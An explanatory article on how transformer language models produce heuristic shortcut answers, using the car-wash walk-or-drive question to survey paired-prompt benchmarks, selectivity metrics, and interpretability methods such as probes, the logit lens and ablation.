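# Circuits behind heuristic shortcuts and answer override in transformer language models

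## Shortcut answers and the parts of a transformer that produce them

Large language models sometimes give the answer that a surface feature of the prompt suggests, even when they have the information to give a better one. Researchers have begun to look for the model components that produce such answers. Most of this work concerns transformers, the neural-network design behind most current language models.

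A question about a car wash became the standard example of a shortcut answer in February 2026. Kévin (@knowmadd), a Mastodon user, wrote that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), he tried the question on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. One chatbot reply reprinted in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) made an exception for people with mobility problems but still did not mention that the car had to be there.

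The short distance is the *cue*, the surface feature of the prompt that suggests an answer. "Walk" is the *shortcut answer*, the one the cue favours. It conflicts with an unstated requirement that the car be at the car wash. *Answer override* means that a model, by whatever mechanism, outputs the shortcut answer although information for the correct one is available to it.

A shortcut answer can be right. An answer is a shortcut if it depends on a cue, here the distance, and would stay the same whether or not the errand required the car. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, change the errand from washing a car to buying a gift card at the car wash. Walking is now sensible, so a model that uses only the distance answers correctly. It would also be right about washing a car five kilometres away, where the distance happens to favour driving. A model with the opposite bias,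 which recommends driving whatever the errand, would answer the original question correctly without using any information about the car. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, make the general point in terms of performance and competence. A model can perform well through some process other than the ability under test, and it can make some errors despite having that ability.

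The idea that a network may follow surface regularities instead of the intended computation predates chat assistants. McCoy and colleagues wrote about syntactic heuristics in 2019 and Geirhos and colleagues about shortcut learning in 2020, and later work on language models cites both for this idea.

### One prompt through a transformer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The car-wash question has about twenty. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector at each token position, called the *residual stream*, is then updated as it passes through a stack of blocks with the same structure. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself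 but lets layers pass information to each other by reading from it and adding to it.

Each block contains a set of *attention heads* and a *feed-forward layer*, also known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). In notation close to that of Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, the update at one position is

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta h^{(\ell)}_{\text{attention}} + \Delta h^{(\ell)}_{\text{MLP}}$$

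where $h^{(\ell)}$ is the stream after block $\ell$. The attention term is the sum of what the individual heads write. The MLP takes as its input the stream with the attention term already added, so within a block the order is attention first, MLP second. (The equation leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each component reads it.)

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head at position $i$ computes a *query* vector $q_i$ from the stream there. At every position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a *key* $k_j$ and a *value* $v_j$. All of these are learned linear projections of the stream. The head then computes

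$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{head output at } i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and the softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one. Queries and keys determine where the head copies from, while values and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, which is useful for studying shortcuts. A head could in principle put most of its weight on "50" and write something like "short trip" into the last position. Whether real models contain such heads is an empirical question.

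A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the order of the sentences matters. At the word "car" in the opening sentence, no component has access to the distance. At the tokens that state the distance, the model can combine it with the wish to wash the car. The model can combine both with the choice between walking and driving only at the end of the question.

The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes an interpretation from earlier work by Geva and colleagues, in which each entry between the two matrices, called a *neuron*, acts as a pattern detector. Its activation sets how much of one fixed vector the layer adds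 to the stream. A neuron that responds to short trips could raise the score of "walk" without access to the rest of the prompt, as long as an attention head had moved the distance information to the neuron's position.

After the last block, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an output matrix, the *unembedding*. This gives one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. For the car-wash question the quantity of interest is the *logit difference*, the score of "walk" minus the score of "drive". A difference of 2 makes "walk" about 7.4 times as probable as "drive", since $e^2 \approx 7.4$. (Assistants that reply in full sentences face the choice at whichever position comes just before the word that commits them.)

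Because every component adds to the stream, the logit difference is itself a sum. Ferrando and colleagues write the logits as the contribution of the original embedding, plus that of every head, plus that of every feed-forward layer. If one treats the final normalisation as a fixed scale, the same holds for the difference:

$$z_{\text{walk}} - z_{\text{drive}} = D_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} D_{\text{head}} + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} D_{\text{MLP}}$$

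So "walk" wins whenever the positive terms outweigh the negative ones. The positive total may come from one large term or hundreds of small ones, so the answer need not be decided at any single place in the model. A component whose own term is near zero can still have a large effect by changing the input to later components.

Millière and Buckner describe the network as a graph, with heads or neurons as nodes and the flow of information as edges. A *circuit* is a subgraph that implements some behaviour. In practice, a proposed circuit is a claim that a particular subgraph accounts for the behaviour, and the claim needs testing by intervention. A circuit for "walk" might consist of the imagined distance head, the imagined short-trip neuron and the path between them.

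Current models vary the design. Liang and colleagues list several variants, including blocks where the MLP reads the stream before attention has added to it, attention where several heads share keys and values, and MLPs split into "experts", only some of which run for each token. In all of these variants, the components still add their output to the stream.

### Prefill and the key-value cache

A model handles the prompt and its own reply in two phases. During *prefill*, it runs all prompt tokens through all blocks and fills the *key-value (KV) cache* with the keys and values that the heads compute at every position. Then, for each token it generates, the model computes a query, attends over the stored keys and values, and adds the new token's key and value to the cache. Caching avoids processing the whole prompt again for every new token, but it takes memory. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026)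 reports about 557 megabytes, or nearly 150 kilobytes per token, for a context of roughly 3,800 tokens in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model with 36 layers.

The first token of the reply is predicted from the residual stream at the last prompt position, so a model that answers in a single word has done all the relevant computation by the end of prefill.

In the deeper blocks, the cached key and value at a position are computed from a stream that already contains information from earlier tokens. The entry for the full stop after "50 meters away" could therefore carry a conclusion, such as that the trip is short enough to walk, which the answer position can use without attending to the number. Later tokens cannot revise that entry. They can only give it less weight or add something that counteracts it. Bojie Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, a preprint from the company Pine AI,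 reports evidence for such conclusions in prompts about order cancellations. When the cached entry for an order's status was refreshed but the later entries were left alone, the model still acted on the old status.

### Four explanations of a wrong answer

Suppose a model recommends walking to the car wash. At least four explanations of the model's internal computation are consistent with this output, and they make different predictions about its activations.

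Perhaps the model never computed the correct answer. It may represent the car, the washing and the distance, but not the requirement that the car has to be there. In that case, a probe (a simple classifier trained on internal activations) should fail to detect the requirement in new scenarios, and the requirement should not make "drive" the leading answer at any layer. Copying in activations from a prompt that states the requirement might still correct the answer, if the later layers can use them. A model can also compute only part of what the answer requires. In the six open-weight models studied in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a readout from the earliest layer examined kept rising with the true number of items beyond the range in which the models count reliably, though more slowly than within that range. At the last layer, the readout fell as the number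 rose. The models had some information about magnitude, but the later layers did not turn it into an exact count. It is generally hard to show that a model lacks a piece of information, because a linear probe can miss information in a form it cannot read or at a position nobody examined.

A second possibility is a *routing failure*, in which the model represents the information it needs but that information does not influence the answer. Here the probe should succeed, but changing the represented information in place should barely affect the logit difference. The heads at the answer position might not attend to the tokens that hold the information, or might copy it in a form that later components and the unembedding do not respond to. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, argue that failures of the car-wash type are routing problems. Their probes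 distinguish prompts with the hidden requirement from prompts without it at 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88% in GPT-OSS-20B. These accuracies alone do not show that the models derived the requirement, because the two kinds of prompt also differ in wording and the probes may be detecting that difference.

Alternatively, the model may have had the correct answer in the lead until a later component replaced it, which is called *late overwriting*. The architecture allows this because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, information in the residual stream persists unless another layer actively deletes it. They also saw hints that some heads and neurons delete information by writing the negative of what they read. If late overwriting occurs in the car wash example, applying the output matrix to an intermediate layer (the logit lens) should show "drive" ahead. A late component should then contribute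 strongly towards "walk", and removing that component should bring "drive" back.

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) attributes miscounts of repeated words to an MLP block that "overwrites" the correct count. The block sits at 85–93% of the network's depth in the five Llama and Qwen models he studied, which have 1 to 7 billion parameters. The word "overwrites" could mislead, because his probes still decode the correct count at the layers where the wrong answer forms, so the count remains in the stream. Decoding the count with a probe also doesn't show that it led in the model's own output scores. He reports that removing the block changes the wrong output, but this doesn't show that it restores the correct one.

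The fourth account is that the model has only heuristics, each tied to some feature of the prompt, and no correct procedure to suppress. It answers correctly when the sum of these heuristics happens to favour the right token. If so, the same components should be at work in correct and incorrect answers, and none should be reliable across all inputs. Removing the components that respond to distance should damage the gift-card answer too. On the original question, removing them should leave only the general preference of the remaining components, rather than reveal that the model had already worked out "drive".

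The last two accounts can be hard to separate in practice, as a study of closing parentheses in computer code shows. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) examined seven models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters on four versions of the task, which call for one, two, three or four closing parentheses. The researchers tested whether each head's or neuron's own contribution, passed through the unembedding, ranked the correct token above the other three. Most components that did well did so on only one version. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of 1,024 heads reached 70% accuracy on a single version, six on two versions, and just one on all four. These look like narrow heuristics, except for the one head that worked on all four versions, which was right almost every time and beat the full model's average of 96%. Rai and colleagues conclude that the errors come from unreliable components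 outweighing reliable ones, and scaling up the most reliable components raised some models' accuracy on the task from 0% to around 100%. These results don't require the correct answer to have ranked first at an earlier layer and then been overtaken, because a reliable contribution can be present in the final sum but too small to determine the output.

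## Behavioural tests with paired prompts

Before looking for the components behind a shortcut answer, researchers need to know what the answer depends on. They can find out without examining the model's internals, by changing one fact in the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. Most tests of the car-wash failure don't include a second prompt with the changed fact.

The largest early test came from Opper, a company that runs a gateway to many vendors' models. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes asking 53 models the question as a forced choice between "drive" and "walk", with a field for the reason. Eleven models chose driving on a single run, but only five chose it every time over ten repeat runs.

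Some of the correct answers were given for reasons unrelated to the car. Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro justified driving by saying that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the repeat runs, Sonar gave the same argument but concluded "walk" each time. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, answered "drive" ten times out of ten, against four out of ten for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The small model may simply lean towards driving, and a single question can't rule that out.

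Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help with this. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 brainteasers in 20 categories. One category covers objects that have to travel with the person. An example is whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres away to have a boat repaired. Accuracy in this category averaged 40%, tied for the lowest of all categories, with 0% for GPT-4o and 73% for Claude Opus 4.6. No question has a counterpart in which walking would be right, so a model that habitually chose the vehicle would do well. The category also has only five questions. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the totals of 300 answers per model imply three, in which case a single answer changes a model's score in the category by 6.7 points.

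Tang calls the questions trivially easy for humans but ran no human baseline. Wunderlich reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people chose driving when asked the original car-wash question.

### Selectivity

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues give the model two versions of every scenario. The hidden constraint applies in the *Active* version, while the *Removed* version changes a fact so that it no longer applies, as with the gift-card errand. Driving is the cautious action in both.

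Let $p_A$ be the probability that the model picks the cautious action in the Active version, and $p_R$ the probability that it picks the same action in the Removed version. *Selectivity* is the difference:

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that answers "drive" exactly when the car has to be at the destination has a selectivity of 1. A model that always answers "drive", always answers "walk", or answers at random has a selectivity of 0.

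A model can lose selectivity in two ways. *Over-activation* (OA) means applying a constraint that is absent, and its rate is $p_R$. *Under-activation* (UA) means missing a constraint that is present, as in the car-wash failure, and its rate is $1 - p_A$.

An ordinary benchmark of hidden-constraint questions measures only $p_A$. For a fair comparison, Li and colleagues average the accuracy on the two versions, which they call selective balanced accuracy (SBA):

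$$\mathrm{SBA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_A + (1 - p_R)\big) = \frac{1 + S}{2}$$

Subtracting this from $p_A$ gives the amount by which the ordinary score overstates the paired one:

$$p_A - \mathrm{SBA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_A + p_R - 1\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_R - (1 - p_A)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{OA} - \mathrm{UA})$$

The ordinary score is therefore too high for models that over-apply constraints more often than they miss them, and too low for models that do the reverse. It is accurate only when the two errors are equally common.

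For GPT-5.4, $p_A$ is 0.92 and $p_R$ is 0.31. Its selectivity is 0.61 and its SBA is 0.805, so ordinary accuracy overstates its performance by 0.115. The identity gives the same number from the two error rates, as half of 0.31 minus 0.08. (The published figure is 0.111, because the unrounded inputs are 0.916 and 0.306.)

Models with the same selectivity can make different errors. A model with $p_A = 0.8$ and $p_R = 0.2$ has the same selectivity as one with $p_A = 1$ and $p_R = 0.4$, although the second never misses a constraint. Studies of these models' internals would need to examine the two rates separately, since the errors may have different causes.

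### Varying the distance

With open-weight models, researchers can read exact probabilities instead of sampling answers, and they can vary the cue in small steps. Li and colleagues did this with seven models from the Qwen and GPT-OSS families. They appended a fixed marker, "Final:", to the start of the model's reply and computed a score

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

which is in effect the logit difference between the two answers, positive when the model prefers walking.

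At 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred walking on all six phrasings of the car-wash question. Across that question and two similar ones, about filling the tank and replacing a flat tyre, those six models got 9 of 108 prompts right.

For the sweep, Li and colleagues then asked the question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving is correct at every distance, and they call the resulting scores the conflict curve. They made a control curve by asking about a trip to a coffee shop at the same distances, where the sensible choice changes from walking to driving as the distance grows.

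If the constraint worked as a gate, the distance would stop mattering as soon as the errand required the car. The conflict curve would be flat and below zero everywhere, whatever the control curve did. If the constraint were only one more consideration, the conflict curve would have the shape of the control curve, moved down by some amount $\delta$:

$$s_{\text{conflict}}(d) \approx s_{\text{control}}(d) + \delta$$

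The results look like the second case. The two curves correlate at 0.80 or higher in all 21 combinations of model and scenario, and the average shift in the car-wash scenario ranges from −2.0 to −10.1 log-odds. The table gives the car-wash figures from Li and colleagues.

| Model | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | First distance at which the car-wash score favours driving | Mean shift | Correlation |
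|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km | −10.1 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 200 m | −4.9 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 500 m | −7.1 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km | −2.9 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 1 km | −2.4 | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km | −2.0 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m | −2.5 | 0.92 |

A parallel shift means that the errand pushes the model towards driving about as much at 10 metres as at 10 kilometres, while the distance keeps its usual influence. The model in effect trades the requirement off against the distance, which makes no sense for this question because the car has to be at the car wash however short the distance is.

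GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that prefers driving at 100 metres on every phrasing, shows the same pattern. Its conflict curve still falls with distance, and its shift of −2.5 is close to the −2.0 of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, which gets the question wrong. But in the control, GPT-OSS-120B barely prefers walking even for a coffee 10 metres away (+0.9, against +4.6 for GPT-OSS-20B), so a modest shift is enough to make it prefer driving. In the tyre scenario, its average shift is only −0.5, and it slightly prefers walking at 10 metres. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, has the largest shift of all seven models but still recommends walking, because its preference for short walks is so strong.

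The correlations alone are weaker evidence against a gate than they appear. Any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate well, and flattening one by a constant factor does not change the correlation. A constraint that weakened the influence of distance without removing it would therefore also produce a high $r$. Qwen3-4B shows some sign of this, with curves 13.9 apart at 10 metres but only 10.1 apart on average. Six of the car-wash curves provide better evidence against a gate because they favour walking at short distances and driving at longer ones, which a gated curve would not do.

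The control also names a different destination from the car-wash prompt and doesn't mention a car, so the constraint isn't the only difference between them. Part of the shift could come from an association between the word "car" and driving, without the model inferring that the car needs to be at the car wash.

Sweeps of two other cues, the price at a cheaper venue that could not provide the service and the distance someone would have to carry a heavy purchase, gave similar curves. Correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.94. The shifts were large enough that most of the models chose correctly at every value, so a model can be right across a whole range of cue values without a gate. Li and colleagues did not draw this conclusion from two further sweeps, which varied the time saved and how car-related a venue's name sounded, because the control curves in those sweeps never crossed from one answer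 to the other.

They also tried occlusion, which means replacing one phrase in the prompt and measuring how far the score moves. Replacing the distance moved all seven models towards driving, whereas replacing the goal had effects in both directions on the car-wash question. The ratio of the distance effect to the goal effect depends heavily on the replacement text. In Qwen3-8B the ratio was 38 when the new phrases contradicted the old ones ("100km away", "buy a coffee"), but 7.6 when they were vague ("not far from my home", "take care of something"). In GPT-OSS-120B it fell from 4.2 to 0.5, so the vague replacements made the goal look more important than the distance. The replacements are not equivalent, since "not far" still implies a short trip and 100 kilometres is an extreme one. Li and colleagues therefore treat the occlusion results as qualitative.

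### How common the failure is

Three errands are a small sample. The Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), also from Li and colleagues, has 500 prompts that combine four kinds of cue (a short distance, a quick method, a low price or a name that sounds right) with five kinds of hidden constraint. *Presence* constraints require an object to be at the destination, as in the car-wash errand. The other four cover means that cannot do the job, preconditions that are not met, venues that don't offer the service, and steps or time windows that prevent the action.

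Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times. On the 142 prompts where a constraint applies, mean accuracy was 84.2%. Accuracy was 61.5% for presence constraints and 82–93% for the other families. Presence was the hardest family for 12 of the 14 models, and Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4% on it. In 19 scenarios that varied the strength of the same cue, accuracy was 70.0% with the strong version, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one, which agrees with the distance sweeps.

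GPT-OSS-120B, the model that was right in the probability test, scored 31.7% on HOB's presence prompts and chose driving in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs. The probability test measures the model's preference before it generates any text, and that preference evidently need not match the model's full reply. The tests also differ in wording and distances, so it is unclear which difference matters most. An experiment that examines activations at a forced answer position could therefore be studying a different decision from the one users see.

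HOB also contains 141 prompts with the constraint removed. Of the 14 models, 11 were less accurate on these than on the main prompts, which suggests that some of the correct answers on the main prompts came from a cautious default. But the rewritten prompts are poor controls because they differ from the originals by ten words on average, and only 4 of 100 audited pairs met the standard that Li and colleagues later set for a minimal edit.

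### Minimal pairs in CORE-100

They built CORE-100 to meet that standard. It has 100 scenarios in which the Active and Removed versions differ by at most two words in length. One edit changes "couch" to "lamp", which makes the object light enough to carry. Five people judged each version, and they kept a scenario only if at least four judges agreed on the better action and the edit reversed their choice. The team finalized each batch of scenarios before running any model on it and preregistered the main analysis.

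Ten models then had to choose between two labelled options, seven times per prompt. The last column below gives $p_A$ for only the 16 presence scenarios.

| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | $p_A$, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
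| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | not given |

All ten models over-activate more than they under-activate, so ordinary accuracy overstates how well each one performs. It also ranks the models differently than selectivity does. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first on the Active prompts, with every one correct, but fourth on selectivity. It usually chose the cautious action in both versions of 19 scenarios, and it did not usually miss the constraint in any. Llama 4 Scout usually chose the cautious action in both versions of 39 scenarios and usually missed the constraint in 19.

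Only DeepSeek V4 Pro exceeds the human figure of 0.867. That figure overstates human performance because the same ratings were used to drop scenarios on which people disagreed. The raters found the Removed versions less natural than the Active ones. Some over-activation might come from models treating an unnatural prompt as the more usual situation, though nobody has tested this.

Over-activation is about equally common in all five constraint families, at 19–28%, whereas under-activation occurs mostly in the presence family. Pooled over the models, $p_A$ is 0.73 for presence and at least 0.92 for every other family. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models choose driving in only 46% of samples. This breakdown was not part of the registered analysis, but it agrees with HOB. A general tendency to be cautious can't explain why one family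 is so much harder than the rest.

Two further versions of each prompt test whether models can use the constraint once it is stated. One adds the missing fact, for example that the couch is too heavy to carry. The other adds an irrelevant clause of similar length, about the colour of the couch's cover. Scores were higher with the relevant clause than with the irrelevant one by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, and by at most 7 for the others, which had less room to improve. The irrelevant clause changed almost nothing, so the gain comes from the content of the added fact. These models can act on the constraint when the prompt states it, but otherwise have trouble inferring it or giving it enough weight once they have inferred it.

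CORE-100 used models as they stood in July 2026. SaliTrap, the benchmark in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, covers slightly newer ones. Its 1,145 tasks are impossible as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and contain numbers that can prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem and declined the task in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. These rates don't estimate how often the failure occurs in ordinary use, because the benchmark was built to favour tasks that had already made a model fail. The tasks are also unpaired. Every one has an impossible premise, so a model that objected to everything could score well. There doesn't yet appear to be a published test of this kind, paired or unpaired, for models released since the summer of 2026.

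### Prompting fixes and automated judges

A prompt that makes a model more cautious everywhere will raise its score on constraint questions without making it more selective. Reported prompting fixes for the car-wash failure usually don't rule this out. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the car-wash question rose from 0% to 85% when the prompt told it to set out the situation, task, action and result (STAR). The test had no gift-card version, so the gain could reflect general caution.

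A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tried the same scheme on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scheme scored 100% on its own, but 0% and 30% inside two longer prompts of the kind a product would use. Of the 20 replies in the 30% condition, 2 correctly recommended driving and mentioned that the car had to be there, 4 recommended driving without mentioning this, and 5 mentioned it without recommending driving. Detection relied on matching text patterns, which is crude, but the counts suggest that a model can mention a constraint or act on it without doing both.

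Li and colleagues used CORE-100 to test three prompts on four models, asking each model to think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by a statistically reliable amount. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by 0.041. Six of the estimated changes were negative. A fourth prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 much worse. Its over-activation rose by 0.31, but its accuracy on Active prompts barely changed, so an ordinary benchmark would have missed the harm.

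Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised its accuracy on Active prompts by only 0.004. Its accuracy was 1.00 in every family except presence, where it was 0.47, so the prompt left nearly all of its car-wash-type errors in place. Li and colleagues attribute the small gain to near-ceiling accuracy, but the model had room to improve on presence. One possible reason it didn't is that the format puts the choice on the first line, so a model that does no hidden reasoning beforehand would choose before writing its list.

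With the same prompt on HOB, GPT-5.4 answered 74.8% of the 500 test prompts correctly all ten times, up from 65.8% without it. Llama 4 Scout improved by 6.6 points, to 57.8%. Its gain came from the prompts without a constraint, while its score on the prompts with one fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds, so a shift towards caution can't explain its gain. Differences in the benchmarks' format, grading or quality of pairs could explain why their results disagree.

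A second conflict is harder to dismiss because the two papers share three authors. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li and colleagues used another set of 100 scenarios drawn from HOB. On this set, GPT-5.4's accuracy was only 3 points higher with the constraint than without it, compared with 22 points on CORE-100. The four prompts also widened that gap far more, by 44 to 47 points on average across ten models. CORE-100 has the better-validated pairs and probably deserves more trust, but such a large difference means that over-activation rates depend partly on the test items.

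Grading can also distort these rates. Many benchmarks use a second language model as a judge, and telling the judge what each item tests can make it mark correct answers as wrong. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers whose choices they already knew. When the judge saw only the question, the correct answer and the response, it was right every time. When it also saw the constraint from the Active version, it still graded all 360 answers correctly where that constraint applied, but it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to Removed prompts as wrong. Grading this way would show almost total over-activation in models that got 80% of those prompts right. HOB's judge did not have quite this problem, because its instructions for Removed prompts stated that there was no constraint. Even so, human graders agreed with it less often on those prompts (75–87%) than on the others (89–97%).

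### Where behavioural evidence stops

The distance sweeps fit most easily with a model that adds up separate heuristics for the distance and the errand. The components' contributions add up, so one group of components could produce the distance curve and another the constant shift. But a single late component that uses both the distance and the errand could produce the same curves. So could a model in which "drive" was the leading answer at a middle layer and became less favoured in later layers, because the score measures only the final output.

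Asking a model about the constraint separately also doesn't show whether the model used its knowledge of the constraint in the original task. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, four models that had noticed an impossible premise but carried on regardless were then asked about the underlying fact, without the original task. They answered correctly in more than 90% of those cases, so they evidently had the knowledge stored.

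Li and colleagues say their sweeps show how outputs depend on inputs but do not describe a circuit, and they name probing and activation patching on minimal pairs as the next step. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* applies both methods to two open-weight models. Paired prompts can show that an answer depends more on the distance than on the errand, but not which attention head, feed-forward layer or cached entry is responsible.

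## How internal explanations are tested

To find the parts of a model responsible for an answer, researchers either measure activations or change them. Measuring them with probes or the logit lens shows that some information is present at a given place in the network. Ablation, activation patching and path patching support stronger claims because they change a component's output and show the effect on the answer.

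### Probes

To train a probe, researchers run the model on labelled prompts, say half with a hidden constraint and half without, and save the residual stream $h$ at one layer and token position. They then fit a logistic regression:

$$\hat{p}(\text{constraint} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The training prompts determine the direction $w$ and the offset $b$. If the probe is accurate on new prompts, the activations at that place separate the two kinds of prompt along a single direction.

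A probe's success doesn't mean the model has inferred the constraint. A residual stream with 4,000 entries gives the probe 4,000 weights, enough to fit almost any labelling of a few hundred prompts. Even if the probe works on new prompts, it may be detecting a difference in wording. It helps to test the probe on scenarios with different vocabulary, and to train a second classifier on the words of the prompt alone. If that classifier does equally well, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model inferred the constraint.

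Nor does it mean that the model uses the information. To test this, researchers can edit the stream along the probe's direction:

$$h' = h + (c - w \cdot h)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

This intervention sets the projection onto $w$ to a chosen value $c$, such as the average for prompts of the other kind, and leaves everything perpendicular to $w$ unchanged. If the answer changes, the direction has some influence on it. If the answer stays the same, the reason may be a routing failure, or the later layers may be reading the constraint along a different direction that only correlates with $w$.

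### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's own output step to an intermediate layer:

$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U \,\mathrm{norm}\big(h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding and norm is the final normalisation. At the last layer this gives the model's actual logits, and at an earlier layer it gives the logits the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the logit difference is a mostly linear function of the residual stream, so the same readout works on the output of a single head or feed-forward layer.

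If the lens shows "drive" ahead of "walk" at layer 20, the residual stream there already favours "drive" in the form that the output step uses. Late overwriting requires this, and a probe can't establish it. Unlike a probe, the lens has no trained weights of its own, so it can't overfit.

The lens misses information that doesn't point towards an output token. A representation of "the car has to be there" need not point towards the token "drive", so if "drive" never leads in the lens, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the requirement. A token can lead at a middle layer incidentally, if later layers use that direction for something else, so a claim that later layers overwrote an answer also needs support from ablation.

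### Ablation

Ablation replaces the output $a_c$ of a component $c$ with a reference value $r$ and measures the change in the logit difference, LD:

$$\Delta_c = \mathrm{LD}(x) - \mathrm{LD}(x;\ a_c \leftarrow r)$$

A large $\Delta_c$ means that the answer to prompt $x$ depends on the component producing its actual output rather than $r$, so the choice of $r$ affects the result. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score for "drive" when the errand requires the car and 1 when it doesn't, and that the two kinds of prompt are equally common. On a prompt that requires the car, replacing the head's output with zero lowers the score by 3. Replacing it with the head's average output lowers the score by 1, and replacing it with the output from a prompt that doesn't require the car lowers it by 2. Only the last method, called resample ablation, isolates the head's response to the errand. Zero ablation also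 counts the 1 point that the head adds on both kinds of prompt.

Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning inside a network, and the later layers may never have received it in training. An average can also be a value that no actual prompt produces. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that even small changes to the replacement values can undermine a circuit that seemed to work. It proposes proving mathematically that a circuit still accounts for the behaviour across a range of replacement values.

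A small effect from ablating a component doesn't show that the component does nothing, because other components may compensate for its loss. The standard example comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task Wang and colleagues studied in 2022 in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Certain late attention heads, called *name movers*, copy the right name to the output. When researchers ablate one, backup heads that normally do little start copying the name.

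Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which this self-repair made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6. Researchers can detect self-repair by comparing the head's direct contribution with the effect of removing it. They can prevent it by holding the later components at their original values during the ablation. They can also ablate the head together with its suspected backups to measure how much the group contributes.

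### Activation patching

Ablating a component disturbs all the information it carries, which may include the prompt's language and topic as well as the fact under study. Activation patching disturbs less of this information because it replaces the component's activation with one from a second prompt that differs in one respect.

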